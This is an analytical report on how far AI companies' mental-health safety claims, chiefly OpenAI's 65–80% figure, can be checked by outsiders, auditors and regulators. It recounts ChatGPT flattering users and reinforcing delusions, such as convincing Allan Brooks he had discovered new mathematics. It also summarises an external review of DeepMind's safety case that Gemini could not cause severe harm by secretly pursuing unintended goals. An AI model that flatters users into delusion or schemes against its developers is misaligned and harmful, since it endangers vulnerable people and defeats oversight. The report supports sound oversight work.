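| Timing | 24 days after the update | No date |
| Test results | Scores for the old and new versions | None, but a link to a separate article with results |
| Outsiders | More than 170 experts, none named | ThroughLine named, other partners not |
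| Weak results | Several, including two that got worse | None |

A reader needs both kinds of document, because the addendum doesn't explain what happens after a filter flags someone and the protocol doesn't show how often the filter works. The article Anthropic links to does report weak results, including Opus 4.5's low rate of correcting course in older conversations.

The protocol is least informative about what Anthropic does when someone else, such as a worried relative, reports that a user is in danger. It says that the company has internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent the risk is, but not whether anyone will then contact the user, a relative or an emergency service. A relative therefore can't learn from it whether to report a conversation to Anthropic or call for help directly. SB 243 requires companies to publish "details" of their protocols but doesn't define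 how much detail is enough.

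## How far the published accounts can be checked

Laws can make a company publish its crisis protocol or test results, but readers still need a way to check whether they are accurate. Anyone with an account can check some of the companies' claims. The evidence for most of the rest is in the companies' own records, and even those can't show whether fewer people are coming to harm.

### Five kinds of claim

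Most of what companies say about guardrails and outside experts falls into five kinds of claim, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | What would confirm it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | The feature working on an ordinary account | Anyone who can use the product |
| The company consulted experts | Names, dates and tasks, confirmed by the experts | The company and the experts |
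| The experts' advice changed something | The written advice, and the plan or model before and after it | Usually only the company |
| A test score improved | The test conversations, the criteria, each grade and both versions of the model | The company, unless it publishes them |
| Harm to users fell | What happened to users afterwards, compared with similar people who used the older version | Nobody has all of it |

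Common Sense Media's testers could link a parent's account to a teenager's, which showed that the alert feature existed. But most of their alerts never arrived, and the testers couldn't see why.

Experts can confirm their own part in a project if their contracts allow it, but a reader can't ask 170 unnamed people. The experts' influence is even harder to confirm than their participation. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's release of mathematical results with the mathematicians' advice only because the mathematicians had published it.

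Harm is the hardest thing to measure because the evidence is split between organisations. OpenAI has the conversation but cannot see whether the user then phoned a relative or went to hospital. A hospital that admits him probably does not know what ChatGPT told him. A study could combine their records with users' consent, but it would have to be very large. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 1,000 at-risk users attempts suicide in a given month and a safer model would cut that by a fifth. Researchers would need about 350,000 people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has enough users, but it is hard to imagine 700,000 of them agreeing to share their medical records. A smaller study could measure something more common, such as whether people contacted a friend or a helpline after the conversation.

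### What the 65–80% refers to

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT, "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%." This implies that the experts' advice helped produce the reduction. OpenAI counted answers that did not fully comply with its taxonomies, rather than measuring harm to users. These answers could include anything from a missing referral to encouragement of a delusion, so if the update mostly removed minor faults, harm might have fallen by much less than 65–80%.

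OpenAI supported the claim with three sets of figures, which compare different models on different conversations.

| Area | Fall in unwanted answers in live use, against the August GPT-5 | Fall by clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Compliance on a private test, August to October | Fall in failures on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
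| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The last column can be calculated from the one before it. On the psychosis test, failures fell from 73% of answers to 8%, a reduction of (73 − 8)/73, or 89%. Compliance on that test therefore rose by 65 percentage points, which is unrelated to the 65% fall in live use.

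Only the live-use column supports the headline range of 65–80%. Two of its three figures are at the bottom of that range, so the headline slightly overstates the typical improvement.

A company that reports several measures can choose which one to emphasise. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI could accurately have announced a 52%, 61% or 65% improvement. On the two self-harm tests in its system card addendum, failures fell by 47% and 44%. All five figures describe the same update, though the 52% compares it with an older model.

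The suicide figure from live traffic also reflects changes other than the new model. OpenAI attributed the improvement to the model together with "additional safeguards", and by then the company was also moving some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training.

### Why the figures don't fit together

On psychosis and mania, OpenAI's figures imply that the October model gave 35% as many unwanted answers as the August GPT-5 and 61% as many as GPT-4o. If both figures measured the same thing, the August GPT-5 would have given about 1.7 times as many unwanted answers as GPT-4o (0.61/0.35). For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives 2.9 times as many (0.58/0.20).

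That would mean GPT-5 was far worse than a model notorious for flattering its users, which is unlikely. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes a New York Times investigation, describes GPT-5 as less validating than its predecessor and says experts agree that it is safer. The columns probably measure different things, because the clinicians rated answers to difficult conversations while the live figures come from real use. OpenAI did not explain who or what graded the answers from real use.

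Disagreement among the clinicians may also have made the improvement look smaller. Suppose the true share of bad answers fell from 50% to 10%, a drop of 80%, and each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, which is within the range OpenAI reported. Their mistakes on the old answers would cancel out, so they would still call 50% of those bad, but they would call 22% of the new answers bad. The measured drop would then be 56%.

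OpenAI reported how many answers the clinicians rated but not what share they judged undesired, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error, which depends heavily on that share. If the 677 answers on psychosis and mania were independent and split evenly between the two models, and the clinicians judged 40% of GPT-4o's answers undesired, the 95% range around the 39% reduction would be roughly 23% to 51%. Under the same assumptions, if they judged 10% undesired, the range would run from a 64% reduction to a 3% increase.

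The live figures have a different weakness, since OpenAI can measure answers only in conversations that its system flags as sensitive. Suppose the August model gave 100 unwanted answers in flagged conversations and 100 in sensitive conversations the system missed. If the update cut the first group to 35 but the second only to 80, OpenAI would report a 65% reduction when the true one was about 43%. The reported reduction could also be too small, and nobody can tell whether it is too large or too small without examining a sample of unflagged conversations.

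OpenAI acknowledged some of these problems. It called the live figures estimates and said that, because sensitive conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can significantly affect the results. It also warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these, and that the error rates on its private tests don't represent ordinary use. None of these substantial caveats appears beside the 65–80% figure at the top of the announcement.

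### What an outsider can repeat

Outsiders can't repeat the live measurement without access to ChatGPT's conversations, or the private tests without their prompts and criteria. OpenAI said it uses similar tests, written with its physician network, internally. It has since released MentalHealthBench, which others can run, but they can't use it to confirm the rise from 27% to 92% because it uses different conversations.

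The clinicians' comparison is easier to imitate. A university could hire psychiatrists to grade answers from whichever models are still available, without telling them which model wrote each one. It couldn't repeat the comparison exactly, because OpenAI hasn't published the original answers. OpenAI called the clinicians who graded its tests "independent", but they belonged to its own network, and the company decided what to publish.

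Outside tests support part of the claim. In Transluce's simulated conversations and in the tests with the deluded character Lee, the newest OpenAI models did far better than GPT-4o. These results make a large improvement over GPT-4o very believable, but they don't confirm the 65–80% figure, which compares two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart.

### Steven Adler's request for proof

The day after the announcement, The New York Times published an essay by Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021.

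According to DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an edited reprint of Adler's essay, Adler had spent four years at OpenAI and another year studying these issues independently. Altman had defended his plan to allow erotica by saying that OpenAI had mitigated the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT, and Adler wanted the company to prove it.

In 2021, his team found that a text-based role-playing game built on OpenAI's models was producing sexual fantasies, some involving children. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses, partly because it lacked the tools to manage them safely.

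Adler called the October figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis a small step, but objected that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison. He suggested regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way. He also pointed out that OpenAI had released its sycophantic model without running a test that would have cost less than $10 in computing.

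His objection applies to the number of users in distress. OpenAI did publish before-and-after figures for ChatGPT's answers, though with the problems described above.

A series of quarterly figures would be useful but easy to misread. A fall in the share of users showing signs of psychosis could mean that ChatGPT was reinforcing fewer delusions, or that users it had flattered had moved to another chatbot. A rise could mean only that OpenAI had got better at detecting the signs. OpenAI could remove this last problem by running its current detection method on a stored sample of older conversations, if it still had them and its privacy rules allowed it.

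The figures also leave out people whom a chatbot could harm without an obvious emergency. Slashdot reports that mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for psychosis and mania is compatible with this, since most people prone to delusions won't show signs of psychosis in a given week. But a flattering chatbot could affect many of them before OpenAI's system counted them.

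OpenAI has published more results since Adler's essay, including improvements it reported in May 2026 and MentalHealthBench in September 2026. These results measure how its models answer in tests, not how many users are in distress. NPR's 2026 estimate still relied on the figures from autumn 2025.

### Ways to get at the evidence

Outsiders have several ways to check a company's claims, and each gives access to different evidence.

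| Route | What it can reach | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Using the public product | Current features and answers | Withdrawn models, internal flags, reviewers' decisions |
| Open benchmarks | Scores that others can recalculate | Real conversations and most product features |
| Assessors with inside access | Unreleased models, internal tests, some records | Whatever their agreement excludes |
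| Court disclosure | Records about particular users and decisions | Typical users, and anything the court seals |
| Regulators' orders | Internal records, possibly from several companies | What the regulator doesn't request |
| Staff who speak out | Internal disagreements, and tests the company never ran | Recent data, once they have left |

Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, explains in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* why chatbots are harder to study than social media. Researchers can learn what a social media algorithm promotes by collecting public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate their chats.

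Donated chats can be revealing. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, describes how Adler read the long conversation in which ChatGPT helped convince Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Reading it made Adler doubt his own expertise. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These reports are strong evidence that serious cases occur, but they can't show how common such cases are or whether an update reduced them, because people whose conversations went well have little reason to contact a reporter.

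Inside access solves that problem only while the company allows it. Belli gives three examples of social media companies restricting researchers' access. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising. In 2023, Twitter ended free academic access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. An AI company that dislikes an assessor's report could also withdraw access by not inviting the assessor back.

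A court can compel a company to produce records. The Raine case has already brought out allegations about moderation scores that no tester using ChatGPT could have seen, though the full transcripts remain under seal. Even a complete record of one teenager's conversations would not show how ChatGPT responds to most teenagers.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer questions and produce documents about their practices. It could check OpenAI's 65–80% figure by requesting the live failure rates before and after the update, the grading method, and any unpublished results. If it asked several companies the same questions, it could also compare them in a way the public can't. But much of what regulators receive may stay confidential, so they can establish whether a claim is true without the public finding out.

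Former employees can explain why a company made a decision, which documents often leave out. But their accounts may depend on memory, and they may have their own reasons to criticise a former employer. Their accounts can also appear long after the events. Adler described the erotica problem in an essay more than four years after his team found it.

### What reviewers could check at Google DeepMind

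Even careful experts can learn only a limited amount from published documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument was a safety case, which explains in a structured way, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise had little involvement.

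The reviewers could check the logic, read the cited research and look for counterexamples. Google DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding their actions. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update that nobody had tried to hide crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also concluded that the published tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model behaved on those tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities.

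They could not establish some more basic facts:

- whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model
- whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails
- which employees would use it, for what work and under what oversight
- how much harm counted as "severe", so they had to adopt their own definition

The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing more of its reasoning than most companies do. OpenAI's announcement gives far less detail, so a similar review of its 65–80% figure would have less evidence to work with. Reviewers could see that the baselines differ, for example, but could not inspect any graded answers from live use.

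Barrett and colleagues recommend that a company withholding evidence at least disclose that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Where possible, the company should also show the evidence to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further and made some outside checks compulsory. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The company pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

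The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's requirements, including its own published safety framework. The company must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, unredacted. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify the redactions, as far as it can without revealing what they protect. A company that fails to have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

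The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That may be too generous, because an auditor can't do much with vague promises, and Stelling and colleagues found many of these in companies' safety frameworks. Still, audits would add a check that many companies don't promise to carry out themselves, since seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

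SB 315 wouldn't help anyone check the 65–80% figure, because it covers catastrophic risks. It defines these as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain weapons, an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI system escaping control. A thousand suicides after a thousand separate conversations would not count as a single incident. The law's ban on misleading statements wouldn't cover a false statement about how a chatbot treats suicidal users, because the ban applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. The law's special whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on the most serious safety incidents, although the state's general whistleblower law still protects others.

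New York legislators passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In July, DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, described the Illinois law as the only US AI law that required third-party audits. It also reported that a draft federal bill would have the government license audit organisations, and that Virginia had ordered a study of the idea.

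California has since added SB 1119, whose child safety audits are much more relevant to OpenAI's claim. For example, an auditor could examine whether a company's alerts reach parents.

California also regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an entry in its legislation database, reproduces a law that doesn't require any audits but sets rules for the people who do them. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must join a public register. Auditors can't assess their own work or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version dropped that ban, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards may still have a reason to be lenient.

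The most useful requirement may be that auditors describe what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. A similar list would have helped readers of OpenAI's announcement. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to the public.

It is unclear whether the register will cover the child safety audits. The definition of an audit looks broad enough to include them, but under its own terms the law must not affect audits required by statutes that take effect earlier. The governor signed a related law, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

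### Should companies assess themselves?

Belli argues that AI companies shouldn't have the final say on whether their products are safe. Under both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, he says, the company largely chooses the test, defines harmful behaviour and publishes the results without needing anyone to confirm them. He compares this with food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples to check.

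The comparison works well for some guardrails. A law could require alerts to reach a parent within an hour, and an inspector could time them. It works less well for the wording of an answer to a suicidal user, because clinicians often disagree about what a good answer is. If legislators set a standard now, they might force every chatbot to give curt referrals, which some experts consider harmful.

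The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, which reports on public meetings, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that poor audits would create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on. But accountants have long-established agreement on what to count, which AI auditors lack.

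An auditor could check much of the 65–80% figure without deciding what a good answer is or settling the clinical argument about the taxonomies. It could check whether OpenAI graded the August and October answers in the same way, whether the published percentages match the records, and whether the company left out a worse result.

Privacy is the most serious problem with outside checks. To verify the live figures, someone outside OpenAI would have to read what people wrote when they were suicidal or psychotic, and removing names may not hide the identity of someone whose story is unusual. Reviewers wouldn't need many conversations, though. If unwanted answers fell from 10% to 3.5%, a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each version would be enough to put the reduction between about 54% and 73%.

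Finding the cases that OpenAI's detection system missed would intrude on far more people. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, an auditor reading messages at random would need to read about 200,000 to find 100 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and almost all the others would come from people with no connection to the subject. It would be better for the auditor to run its own classifier inside OpenAI's systems, read only the conversations the classifier selected, and take away only totals. This would still miss any cases that both classifiers missed.

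Publishing the prompts that defeat a biological weapons filter could help an attacker. Conversations that test whether a chatbot encourages loneliness are much less dangerous to publish, but a company could train its model on them and raise its score without improving the model much in general. An auditor can avoid this by keeping some test conversations secret from the company.

OpenAI could publish the starting failure rate behind a percentage it advertises without revealing anyone's conversations or how it builds its models. Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding a filter's design or the details of a training method, but a poor one for withholding that rate.
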